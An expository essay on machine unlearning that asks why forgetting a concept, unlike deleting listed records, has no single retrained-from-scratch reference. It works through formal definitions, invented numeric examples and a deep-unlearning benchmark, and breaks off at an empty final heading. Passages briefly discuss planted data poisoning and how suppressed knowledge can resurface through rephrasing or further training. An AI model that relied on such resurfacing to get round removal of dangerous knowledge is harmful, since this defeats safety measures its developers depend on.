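# Why forgetting a concept has no retrained-from-scratch model as its reference

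## Retraining from scratch as the standard for forgetting data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects some data or knowledge. Training adjusts the model's many numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a set of examples. Each example slightly changes many parameters, and no parameter stores one example by itself. Deleting a customer's record from a company's database therefore doesn't change the model. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* that deletion from databases is not enough because models often "remember" the data.

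Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by comparing its result with a model retrained from scratch without the deleted examples. This comparison is well defined when a request lists the records to delete. But many requests now name only a concept to forget, such as a person, a series of novels, an artist's style or how to make a weapon. It is much less clear that any retrained model can serve as the reference for those requests.

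### From a right to a test

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by Cao and Yang (2015), two computer scientists at Columbia University. Systems compute new data from the raw data they collect, then use the results in further computations. A photo service re-encodes a picture, and a recommender uses people's ratings to work out which films are similar. Cao and Yang called the raw data and everything computed from it the data's lineage, and they wanted systems that could forget a record along with its lineage. A member of their laboratory, for example, kept receiving news about a television show that a friend had searched for on his laptop, even after he deleted the search from his history.

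The law was one incentive to make systems forget data. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court. Cao and Yang cared as much about security, where an operator needs to remove examples that an attacker has slipped into the training data of a system such as a malware detector.

"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" defines unlearning as complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained system on every possible input, whether or not that prediction is correct. The paper treats retraining itself as the naive method, sound but slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day to retrain after one sample was removed. The paper's faster method works for algorithms that use the data only through sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, uses counts,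 such as how many malicious programs contain a certain feature. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives exactly the model that retraining would have given. On Zozzle this took less than a second.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, passed in 2016 and in force from 2018, then gave the field its standard motive. Article 17 lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as stored records, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still debated. If it is right, a company must either scrap its model or pay to train a new one whenever one person among many thousands objects. Unlearning was proposed as a cheaper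 alternative that would imitate the retrained model. Researchers call retraining the "gold standard", a term that Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks.

### The definition in symbols

Write $A$ for the training algorithm and $D$ for the training dataset, so that $A(D)$ is the original model. The forget set $S \subset D$ contains the training examples named for removal. The examples that stay, $D \setminus S$, form the retain set, and the reference is

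$$A(D \setminus S),$$

the result of training from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning algorithm $U$ starts from the original model, the forget set and the dataset, and returns a new model $U(A(D), S, D)$. It should arrive where retraining would have arrived, at a fraction of the cost.

A random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so two training runs on the same data end with slightly different parameters. $A(D \setminus S)$ is therefore a probability distribution over models. Cao and Yang recognized this and required only that the unlearned system agree with one of the possible retrained systems. Later definitions are stricter because they compare the whole distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained models. A method that always returned the same rare outcome of retraining would pass Cao and Yang's test but fail the later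 ones.

Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. In the notation of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution over parameters, the condition is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(U(A(D), S, D)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(A(D \setminus S)\big)$$

for every dataset and every forget set. Plain retraining satisfies it trivially. A cheaper route, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe in their survey, is to split the training data into separate shards before training, train one small model on each shard and combine their predictions by vote. When a deletion request arrives, the operator retrains only the small model whose shard contained the example. This has to be in place from the start. It also takes extra storage, and it can cost accuracy, since no single small model sees all the data.

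Approximate unlearning allows some slack. The most common version borrows its form from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how far any one person's record can alter the output of an algorithm. $U$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning algorithm if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

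$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

$R$ can be any collection of models, for example all those that answer a given question correctly. The inequalities require that no such collection be much more or much less probable under unlearning than under retraining. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, $\delta$ adds a small absolute allowance, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues note that other measures of distance are equally legitimate, including ones that compare the models' behavior instead of their parameters. Retraining remains the baseline under any of these measures.

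For large generative models, the reference is mostly theoretical. Retraining one is often prohibitively expensive, and Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all the methods proven to approximate retraining were made for classifiers and do not directly apply to generative models. These obstacles are practical, and with $S$ fixed, everyone can still agree on which model they would train if they could afford it.

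### What a perfect deletion leaves behind

A model can fully meet the definition and still answer questions about the deleted examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the deleted star wrong because few other stars remain. Retraining has removed only the effect of those three examples on the model. The paper proposes calling this operation "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole pattern or concept.

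How much a model owes to one example is something researchers can define. Vitaly Feldman's memorization score (2020) compares models trained with the example and models trained without it. If example $i$ has input $x_i$ and carries the label $y_i$ in the dataset, whether or not that label is right, then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

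where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. The score is high for oddities. Take a picture of a cat that carries the label "chair": a model trained on it can reproduce the label, and a model that never saw it will not call the cat a chair. A typical picture of a cat scores near zero, since the other cats in the dataset teach the same lesson.

Examples also affect predictions on other examples. Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues (2025) measure this as cross-influence, the effect of including example $i$ on the prediction for a different example $j$:

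$$\mathrm{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

Both formulas assume a classification task, but a more general version of the memorization score exists for language models. Together, memorization and cross-influence predict the effect of a deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that if the forget set scores low on both, the right response to the request is to leave the model unchanged. If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, the retrained model fails on the deleted examples and behaves as before on others. If both are high, it also gets other examples wrong.

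In the extreme case of differential privacy, a trained model can depend only slightly on any single record, so deleting one record requires no change to the model, no matter how much it has learned about that record's subject. The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a bound of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records.

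### Ten documents and one fact

In an invented example, ten documents in a training set state the year a small company opened its first shop, and nothing else in the data bears on it. Of the models that training on the full dataset can produce, 98% give the right year when asked. Retraining without one of the documents lowers that share to 97%. Retraining without any of the ten lowers it to 5%, about what guessing might achieve.

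If we treat each document as a question about the year, with the year as its label, its memorization score is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Its cross-influence on each of the other nine documents is also 0.01, since the question is the same.

Suppose a writer asks for one document to be deleted. The reference now answers correctly with probability 0.97. An operator who did nothing would be off by 0.01 on this question, and if $R$ is the set of models that give the right year, both inequalities hold with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$. (Real compliance would require them to hold for every $R$, including sets of models that can recite the deleted document word for word.) An operator who pushed the probability down to 0.05 would miss the reference by 0.92 and fail the retraining standard, even though the writer might be very happy with the result.

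If all ten authors ask for their data to be forgotten, the reference probability of giving the correct year drops to 0.05, and leaving the original model unchanged is no longer acceptable. Retrained models get the year wrong with probability 0.95, while the original model does so with probability 0.02. With $\delta$ still at 0.01, the inequality $0.95 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.02 + 0.01$ holds only if $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 47, which means $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.85. An $\varepsilon$ that large does not meaningfully guarantee that the models are similar.

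The ten single scores add up to 0.10, while the joint effect of the ten documents is 0.93. Scores for single documents miss the effect of the group because the model can still learn the answer from the other nine copies when any one is removed. The three shares also don't show whether the model would still give the answer if nine copies were deleted and one remained. Only another retraining could determine that.

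Someone who wants the model to forget the fact wants the outcome at 0.05. This is easy to arrange in the example because the ten documents are defined as the complete concept set, meaning all the training examples that express the fact. In a real case, such a set has to exist and someone has to find it.

### Information that no record contains

The ten documents state their fact outright, which makes it what Bogen and colleagues call observed information, meaning information present in the training data. Their example is a sentence that gives Susan's phone number as 555-123-4567. An engineer can search the dataset for that sentence, delete it and retrain. The new model may still produce the same digits, because it has learned from other entries what phone numbers look like. The deletion is still complete by the retraining definition, because the deleted sentence did not contribute to the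 output.

Latent information is not in the training data, but a model can infer it from what it learned there. Suppose one training sentence says that Carlos is going to a birthday party at Susan's house this Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may then conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This could be wrong, since, as Bogen and colleagues note, Carlos might join by video call. If Carlos asks for that conclusion to be removed, there is no record of it to put into $S$. Deleting either sentence would prevent this particular inference, but deleting the one about Susan's city would also remove information that nobody asked to remove.

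The same gap can appear after a faithful deletion. A company might retrain a model without any of a patient's records but with those of many similar patients. A user who enters the patient's address and age may then get a good guess at the patient's health. Whether this counts against the deletion depends on what the patient wanted. If the complaint was that the company used the records without consent, Bogen and colleagues allow that retraining may resolve it, and that inferences from other people's properly obtained data may be unobjectionable. If the patient wanted the model to be unable to infer their health, retraining without the records has not achieved that.

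Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for requests that come with a precisely specified forget set. A request to forget Stephen King doesn't specify one, because it could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and each reading would remove different training data. The formula $A(D \setminus S)$ doesn't define a model until $S$ is specified, and naming a concept doesn't specify it.

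## Conceptual arguments: which examples belong to a concept?

People who say that no retrained model can serve as the reference for forgetting a concept may mean any of four things. Suppose someone asks a company to make its image generator forget Spiderman. A critic might say that no set of training images is the Spiderman set, or that many sets qualify equally well. Another critic might accept that one set is right but say that nobody could find all of it among billions of images. A fourth possible objection is that the company could find and delete the right set, but the retrained model would still draw Spiderman.

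The reference would be $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is the complete concept set. No reference exists only if there is no such set at all, because the formula then doesn't define a model. If many sets are equally good, each gives a definite retrained model, so there are too many references, though this might be harmless if the models all behaved alike. If the right set exists but nobody can find it, the reference still exists, as it does for a model that is too expensive to retrain. If the knowledge survives the deletion, the reference exists and may even be affordable to train, but it doesn't give the requester what they wanted.

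Which of these problems comes up depends partly on how we decide whether an example belongs to a concept. We could go by content, so that an image belongs if it depicts Spiderman, but a model trained without any such images may still be able to draw him. Or we could go by effect, and look for a set of examples whose removal leaves the model unable to draw him, but several different sets may have that effect.

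Neither of the two training sentences about Carlos states outright that he will be in Philadelphia. Selecting examples by content therefore leaves nothing to delete, so the reference is the original model, which still draws that conclusion. If we select by effect instead, deleting either sentence is enough to prevent the conclusion, so there are two smallest deletion sets and no obvious reason to prefer one.

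### Too little Spiderman and too much

The Spiderman request comes from Bogen and colleagues, who use it to show how a deletion can be too narrow or too broad. An engineer could remove every in-copyright image of Spiderman they can identify, but pictures of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes might remain, and the retrained model might learn the character from those. The engineer could instead remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That might well stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would also remove much that nobody asked to remove.

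These two proposals answer different questions. A photograph of a red bus does not depict Spiderman, and it is in the broad set only because deleting it might help produce the desired effect. The costume photographs are harder to classify, since reasonable people could disagree about whether they depict the character or a child dressed as him. Bogen and colleagues say that anyone who uses retraining as a baseline must draw such boundaries through "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs."

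The example supports the claim that many sets are equally good, but it doesn't show that there is no set. Even if some images are borderline, many clearly belong to the concept, such as stills from a Spiderman film, and others clearly don't, such as a photograph of a teapot.

The scope of a request about a person can be unclear too. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request that a company delete photographs of someone covers only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs or pictures with the person in the background. Existing deletion laws tend to have a more concrete scope, such as the data attached to a user account, but training datasets usually aren't organized by the person the data relate to. Even after the company chooses which set of pictures to delete, it needs recognition software to find them, and that software makes mistakes, so the company can't be sure it has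 found exactly that set.

In copyright disputes, the evidence a retrained model provides could depend on which examples were removed. Suppose an artist claims that a generated image copies her work. The company might retrain without the work and show that the new model produces much the same image, since independent creation is a defense in United States law. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data, so the company can't easily show that the new model trained without the artist's work. If the retrained model's images look different, the artist can't be sure that removing her work caused the difference, because two training runs on identical data can also produce different images.

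Bogen and colleagues treat the Spiderman case as part of a wider mismatch, which is that removing training data doesn't guarantee the disappearance of similar outputs. They describe four other mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

- Suppressing an output doesn't remove the influence of the training data.
- A model isn't equivalent to its outputs, since a user can supply missing information in the prompt.
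- Nor is it equivalent to the uses people make of those outputs, and an innocuous answer can serve a harmful purpose.
- Removing or suppressing one thing often damages other things, in ways that are hard to predict.

The five are mostly reasons to doubt that a retrained model would satisfy the person who asked for it. None proves that the reference doesn't exist. Bogen and colleagues come nearest to claiming this when they state that there is no obvious or appropriate way to turn an open-ended aim, such as forgetting "Spiderman," into a task for an algorithm.

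### Requests that state a policy

Yoon and colleagues think that a request to forget a concept is a policy about what the model should or shouldn't do, and that the training data can't settle what the policy ought to be. They see this as the main problem, rather than the concept's blurred boundary.

Their simplest case is the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a model must forget this, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Someone could write all the relevant facts into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, and compute what follows from what, but they would still have to choose how far the forgetting should spread. The request to forget Stephen King leaves a similar choice open. So does a request to forget how to make bombs, which could cover only step-by-step instructions or extend to a good deal of ordinary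 chemistry.

This is why Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for named datasets. They call a method suppression if it makes certain outputs less likely, and obfuscation if it scrambles the model's internal representations of a topic. They also distinguish editing a fact, training a model to refuse, and putting a filter around a model without changing its parameters. All of these can be useful, but none aims to match a model retrained without a particular set of data.

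Yoon and colleagues answer five objections to this position. One is that policy-driven removal is a valid sense of "forgetting," and a practical one, since it often needs no access to the training data. They agree that work on such removal is valuable, but object to using the same word for two different guarantees, because readers then can't tell whether a method is claimed to match retraining or only to comply with a policy.

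Another objection is that users are safe as long as the model doesn't answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this where exposure is the only concern. But a model that doesn't answer one set of questions may still output the information when someone rephrases them or trains the model a little further.

A third reason for skepticism is that retraining is expensive, and a standard that nobody can apply may seem pointless. Defenders of the standard reply that it remains an objective even when it is hard to meet. Researchers who can't retrain should name the best available proxy, such as a checkpoint saved before the disputed data was added, or say that they are pursuing a different goal.

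A retrained model may also be the wrong target. It might invent answers because it lacks the evidence the original model had, or it might answer correctly from duplicates and paraphrases in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues consider both outcomes acceptable. Their definition of unlearning doesn't guarantee that the model will answer accurately or withhold the answer, and a model should be free to say what it learned from authorized data.

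Finally, researchers could keep the umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning." Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier has its own guarantee and baseline.

The fact that a person has to choose the policy doesn't seem to rule out a retrained reference. A person also has to decide whether family photographs count as someone's data, and once they have decided, retraining is well defined. Any policy that sorts every training example into those to delete and those to keep has a retrained reference, though a different policy has a different one. This is again the claim that many sets are possible, and choosing a policy selects one of them.

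The argument is stronger when the policy concerns only the model's behavior. "Don't help anyone build a bomb" rules out certain answers but doesn't specify which chemistry textbooks to delete from the training data. A developer might comply by deleting some of them, all of them, or none and training the model to refuse. I think the claim that there is no set of examples to forget is right for such a request, because the request isn't about the training data.

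Deciding which examples belong to a concept is a different problem from unlearning data whose effects have spread. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to unlearn them. The traces may have improved the model's mathematics in general, far beyond the problems they contain, which would make them harder to unlearn. But there is a list of the traces, so the reference is still definite. If the model retrained without them is worse at mathematics, the unlearned model should be worse too.

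### A reference defined by the whole concept

Triantafillou and colleagues make the strongest opposing case. They define forgetting a concept in terms of retraining, starting from statistical learning theory's distinction between training, which reduces a model's error on a finite dataset, and learning, which reduces its expected error on the distribution the dataset came from. They contrast unlearning with untraining, and hold that unlearning should generalize as learning does, from a few examples to everything of the same kind.

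Let $B$ be the behavior or concept to forget, and let $S^{\text{full}} \subset D$ contain every training example that captures $B$. The operator supplies a forget set $S \subseteq S^{\text{full}}$ of representative examples. The unlearning algorithm succeeds if

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two distributions over models are indistinguishable by some agreed measure. For untraining, the right-hand side is $A(D \setminus S)$. If $S$ already contains all of $S^{\text{full}}$, the two goals coincide.

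In the example of the ten documents, an operator who receives one of them should aim for 0.97 if the task is untraining and for 0.05 if it is unlearning. (Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues thus agree that the field needs two terms, but each group gives the word "unlearning" to the task from which the other withholds it.)

In the definition's favor, the target can be definite even if the operator doesn't know $S^{\text{full}}$. Researchers talk about a model's expected error on a distribution they have only sampled, without concluding that the error doesn't exist. It is at least consistent to treat a concept's complete set the same way, as something real that the operator knows only from examples.

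This standard also has an answer to the objection that knowledge can survive retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues require only that the unlearned model do no better on the concept than a model that never trained on any instance of it. If that model can infer something about the concept from the remaining data, the unlearned model is allowed to as well. The standard remains coherent, though it will disappoint anyone who wants the model to reveal nothing about the concept.

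In data poisoning, the complete set plainly exists. An attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data, and the operator discovers only some of them, but which examples the attacker planted doesn't depend on what the operator knows. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithms designed for a fully known forget set fail catastrophically when they receive only part of the corrupted data. An algorithm that removed only the influence of the discovered examples would meet the untraining standard, so we need a reference based on the complete set to explain what went wrong.

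The choice of reference also affects which tests make sense. In a membership inference attack, a tester tries to work out whether a given example was in a model's training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is good evidence of untraining but poor evidence of unlearning, because the attack might still succeed on other examples of the same concept. Triantafillou and colleagues warn against using this test alone to certify that a model has forgotten a dangerous behavior.

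Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning," but these terms don't make clear whether they describe the data given to the algorithm or the resulting change in the model. An operator always supplies some data, and the result can range from no change to the loss of a whole concept. The existing distinction therefore doesn't make new terms unnecessary.

Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition has two limits. The first is that in practice it may be impossible to specify every instance of a behavior in a dataset, which by itself means only that the reference may be impossible to build. The second is that a forget set smaller than $S^{\text{full}}$ doesn't uniquely specify $B$, which seems to me more serious.

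In their illustration with the two circles and the star, the behavior to forget is "being a circle or a star." Someone else could take the same three examples to represent shapes in general. The algorithm receives the same model, the same forget set and the same dataset either way, so it produces the same distribution of unlearned models. Call the two candidate references $P_1$ and $P_2$. If a single algorithm is within $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ of both, then for every set $R$ of models

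$$P_1(R) \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_2(R) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta,$$

and the same holds with $P_1$ and $P_2$ exchanged. When the references are further apart than this, no algorithm can match both of them from the examples alone. The operator has to name the concept as well, and then needs a rule for deciding which training examples capture it.

The analogy with learning is weaker than it looks. In learning theory, the distribution is the process that generates the data, and a random sample gives evidence about it. An operator who picks out a few pictures of Spiderman hasn't sampled them from a process that already separates Spiderman from everything else, so someone has to decide which examples belong to the concept. The attacker made that decision for planted poison, but there may be no one who has made it for an artist's style or a field of dangerous knowledge.

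Triantafillou and colleagues also leave some abilities out of the definition. Their example is edge detection, the ability to find boundaries between regions of an image, which may arise from many different training examples with no natural subset to remove. Almost any photograph contains edges, so deleting all the images that teach a model about them might leave none to train on. A model trained on nothing would not be a useful reference for a model that lacks only one ability.

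### Choosing a threshold

One obvious repair is to admit that membership comes in degrees and fix a cutoff. Give each training example $x$ a score $m(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it expresses the concept, choose a threshold $t$, and define

$$S_t = \{x \in D : m(x) \ge t\}.$$

For every $t$, the reference $A(D \setminus S_t)$ is as definite as any other retrained model. Lowering the threshold deletes more.

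The following invented numbers illustrate what could happen with Spiderman. Each row adds to the deletions in the row above, and the last two columns give the share of retrained models that can still do the task.

| Threshold | What the deletion adds | Images deleted in total | Draw a recognizable Spiderman | Draw other superheroes well |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | Film stills and official artwork | 4,000 | 70% | 95% |
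| 0.6 | Costumes and fan drawings | 9,000 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.3 | Toys and posters in the background | 30,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.1 | Other superheroes | 400,000 | 3% | 15% |

Suppose an unlearning method produces models of which 10% can draw Spiderman. That rate is two percentage points from the reference at a threshold of 0.3 and sixty points from the reference at 0.9, so whether the method has worked depends on which threshold we choose. With $\varepsilon = 0$, a method could pass against both references only if $\delta$ were at least half the gap between 0.70 and 0.08, which is 0.31 and far too large for a pass to mean much.

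So a threshold gives a definite reference to anyone willing to commit to a cutoff. But the cutoff is part of the request, and another requester could reasonably choose a different one, so in general there is a family of references rather than a single one.

The choice of threshold matters more for some concepts than for others. If an attacker marks every poisoned image with the same unusual pattern, a sensible score is 1 for those images and 0 for the rest, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same set. With edge detection, most images might score about the same, and a small change in the threshold could take us from deleting almost nothing to almost everything. Spiderman is somewhere in between. If the models retrained at different plausible thresholds behave alike, I see little harm in picking one as the reference. If they don't, an evaluator could report the result against several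 of them.

The scores also depend on who assigns them. Two groups of annotators could disagree about whether a child in a Spiderman costume is more of a Spiderman image than a drawing of the empty suit, and so get different sets at the same threshold. Another problem is that $D \setminus S_t$ drops whole examples. If a family photograph has a Spiderman poster in one corner, the operator might prefer to crop the photograph, but the dataset would then contain a new image and no longer be a subset of $D$.

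Scoring examples by their measured influence on the model can miss documents that have a joint effect, though it might seem a more objective method. Each of the ten documents scores only 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would delete none of them. Scoring sets of documents would catch their joint effect, but would again raise the question of which set to choose when several would suffice.

### Secrets about you

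Privacy researchers have met a version of this problem. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. No useful database can meet this standard. Suppose somebody already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. They can work out Turing's height from a database that gives average heights, even if his own record was never in it.

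Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's aim with a comparison between what happens with a person's record and what happens without it. In the standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums whether or not she took part in the study. Removing her record wouldn't help her, because the other participants' records would still support the finding.

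Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, used the example to defend the United States Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data, which the critics took as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues replied that the predictions rested on a statistical relationship in the population, and that to count such inferences as violations would be "to define science to be a privacy attack."

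A tweet by pennmkse credits the computer scientist Frank McSherry with phrasing the distinction as one between "your secrets" and "secrets about you." Triantafillou and colleagues point to an August 2016 post on McSherry's blog as a related discussion in differential privacy. On a natural reading, your secrets are things that others could learn only from your data, while secrets about you might be learned from other people's data. Deleting a person's records addresses their secrets, but many requests to forget a concept concern secrets about them.

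For the smoker, the reference without her record exists and is unique, but it leaves her premiums unchanged. To prevent anyone from inferring her risk, we would have to remove enough of other people's records to destroy the finding. We could delete the smokers, the cancer patients, or some of each, so we would again have to choose which set to delete.

The precedent is good evidence that knowledge can survive a faithful deletion. I'm less sure that it settles what people are entitled to ask for. Bun and colleagues think that an inference from population data does the smoker no wrong, but Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone. And if the aim is to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, it hardly matters whose data the model learned from.

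## Formal results on facts that follow from other facts

Deleting either of the two sentences about Carlos was enough to block the conclusion about Philadelphia. If we write down the facts and the rules for drawing conclusions from them, we can list and count all such choices. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) supply the definitions in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their standard, deep unlearning, requires both that a model no longer states a fact and that nobody can deduce the fact from what the model still knows.

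### Camila, Xavier and Wyatt

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, so (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The triples that a model knows form its knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$. A rule leads from one or more premises to a conclusion, and its variables can stand for anyone. One of their rules is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

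If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so Wyatt is Camila's child. (The rule ignores the possibility that Xavier had Wyatt with somebody else.)

The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ contains every fact in $\mathcal{K}$ and everything that follows from those facts under the rules $\mathcal{R}$, including what follows only by way of other conclusions. Suppose a method removes a set of facts $U$ in order to forget a target fact $k$. It has deeply unlearned $k$ if

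$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

A method that removes only the statement about Camila's child fails this test, because anyone who gets the two premises out of the model can derive it from them. The method also has to remove either premise. Wu and colleagues call a set minimal if removing all of it makes the target underivable and removing only part of it doesn't. Each of the family's two minimal sets contains the statement that Wyatt is Camila's child and one premise, either the fact about Wyatt's father or the fact about Camila's husband.

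If each training document states a single fact, deleting the documents for each minimal set of facts gives a different retrained reference. One retrained model can identify Camila's spouse but not Wyatt's father, and the other can identify Wyatt's father but not Camila's spouse, so no unlearning method can closely match both.

The choice arises only because the request requires the target to be impossible to derive. Selecting documents by content would keep both premises and give a single reference, but the retrained model might still infer whose child Wyatt is.

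### Finding the minimal sets

Minimal sets can differ in size. Suppose the knowledge base also contains the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a rule lets us infer from it that Camila's husband is Xavier. Removing the husband fact now requires removing the wife fact too, so the minimal set with the husband fact has three members, while the one with the father fact still has two.

Wu and colleagues find minimal sets by a random search:

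1. Put the target on a list of facts to remove.
2. Find every way of applying a rule that yields the target. For each one that has no premise on the list yet, add one of its premises at random.
3. Treat each added premise as a new target and repeat step 2, since other facts may imply it.
4. When there is nothing left to add, go through the list in random order and restore any fact whose return leaves the original target underivable. Stop when no more facts can return.

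If the search picks the husband fact in step 2, it adds the wife fact in step 3. Step 4 is needed because a later choice can make an earlier one redundant. Step 4 can test facts one at a time because restoring more facts never reduces what can be derived. Running the search repeatedly gives different minimal sets.

Wu and colleagues need these sets to compute a score called recall, which is the share of a minimal set that an unlearning method has removed. Since there may be many minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest share:

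$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|},$$

where $U^*$ ranges over the minimal sets. In the original family, a method that removes only the statement about Camila's child has a recall of 1/2. A recall below 1 always means that the target is still derivable, because any set whose removal blocks the target contains a minimal set.

Finding the best match can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Wu and colleagues cite a textbook for this, but a short argument also shows it. We draw each premise as a point and join two points with a line if those premises together imply the target. To block the target, we must remove at least one end of every line. Finding the smallest set of points that does this is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. If that set has $c$ points, a method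 that removed only the target has a recall of $1/(1+c)$. An algorithm that always computed recall quickly would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

Wu and colleagues instead compute recall over the minimal sets that their search found. This can underestimate a method's true recall, since the method may match a set that the search missed, but can't overestimate it.

### Thirty-two ways to forget one fact

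Suppose a target follows from $m$ separate pairs of premises. No premise belongs to two pairs, and no other facts imply any of the premises. To block the target, we must break every pair, and a minimal set takes exactly one premise from each. That leaves two choices per pair, so there are

$$2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2 = 2^m$$

minimal sets. One pair gives two sets, five pairs give 32, and ten give 1,024. All of them have $m + 1$ members, counting the target, so we can't choose among them by size.

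There are far fewer minimal sets when derivations overlap. If the same premise appears in all five pairs, there are only two, one containing just the shared premise and the other containing the five remaining premises. The first is smaller, which is one reason to prefer it.

Wu and colleagues built a dataset, EDU-RELAT, to study a more realistic network. The dataset describes 100 invented people across four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, the search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. The search is random, so it may have missed some.

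### Four methods on an invented family

Wu and colleagues used invented people because real knowledge bases were too incomplete. For example, some list country A as a neighbor of country B but not B as a neighbor of A. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four existing language models on the facts in EDU-RELAT. They then used each unlearning method to try to remove 55 target facts, one at a time.

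The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by increasing the model's error on the target. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the target less likely but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The other two methods start by training a copy of the model until it overfits the target. The task vector method then shifts the original model's parameters in the direction opposite to the copy's change, while "Who's Harry Potter" lowers the probability of words that became more likely in the copy.

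Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still knows. The table gives average accuracy once a method reaches recall of at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

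Even the best result, 0.77, means losing roughly 160 of the 700 facts to forget one. A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient threshold, since the target can still be derived at that point. Gradient ascent did not have this problem when it only had to remove the target itself. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations.

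Each method is scored against whichever known minimal set it comes closest to, so the lack of a unique target doesn't explain these failures. Cao and Yang's test was similarly lenient, but its alternatives differed only through the randomness of training. Here the alternatives come from different choices about what to delete, and a user might care a great deal which choice the operator makes.

### The cheapest cut

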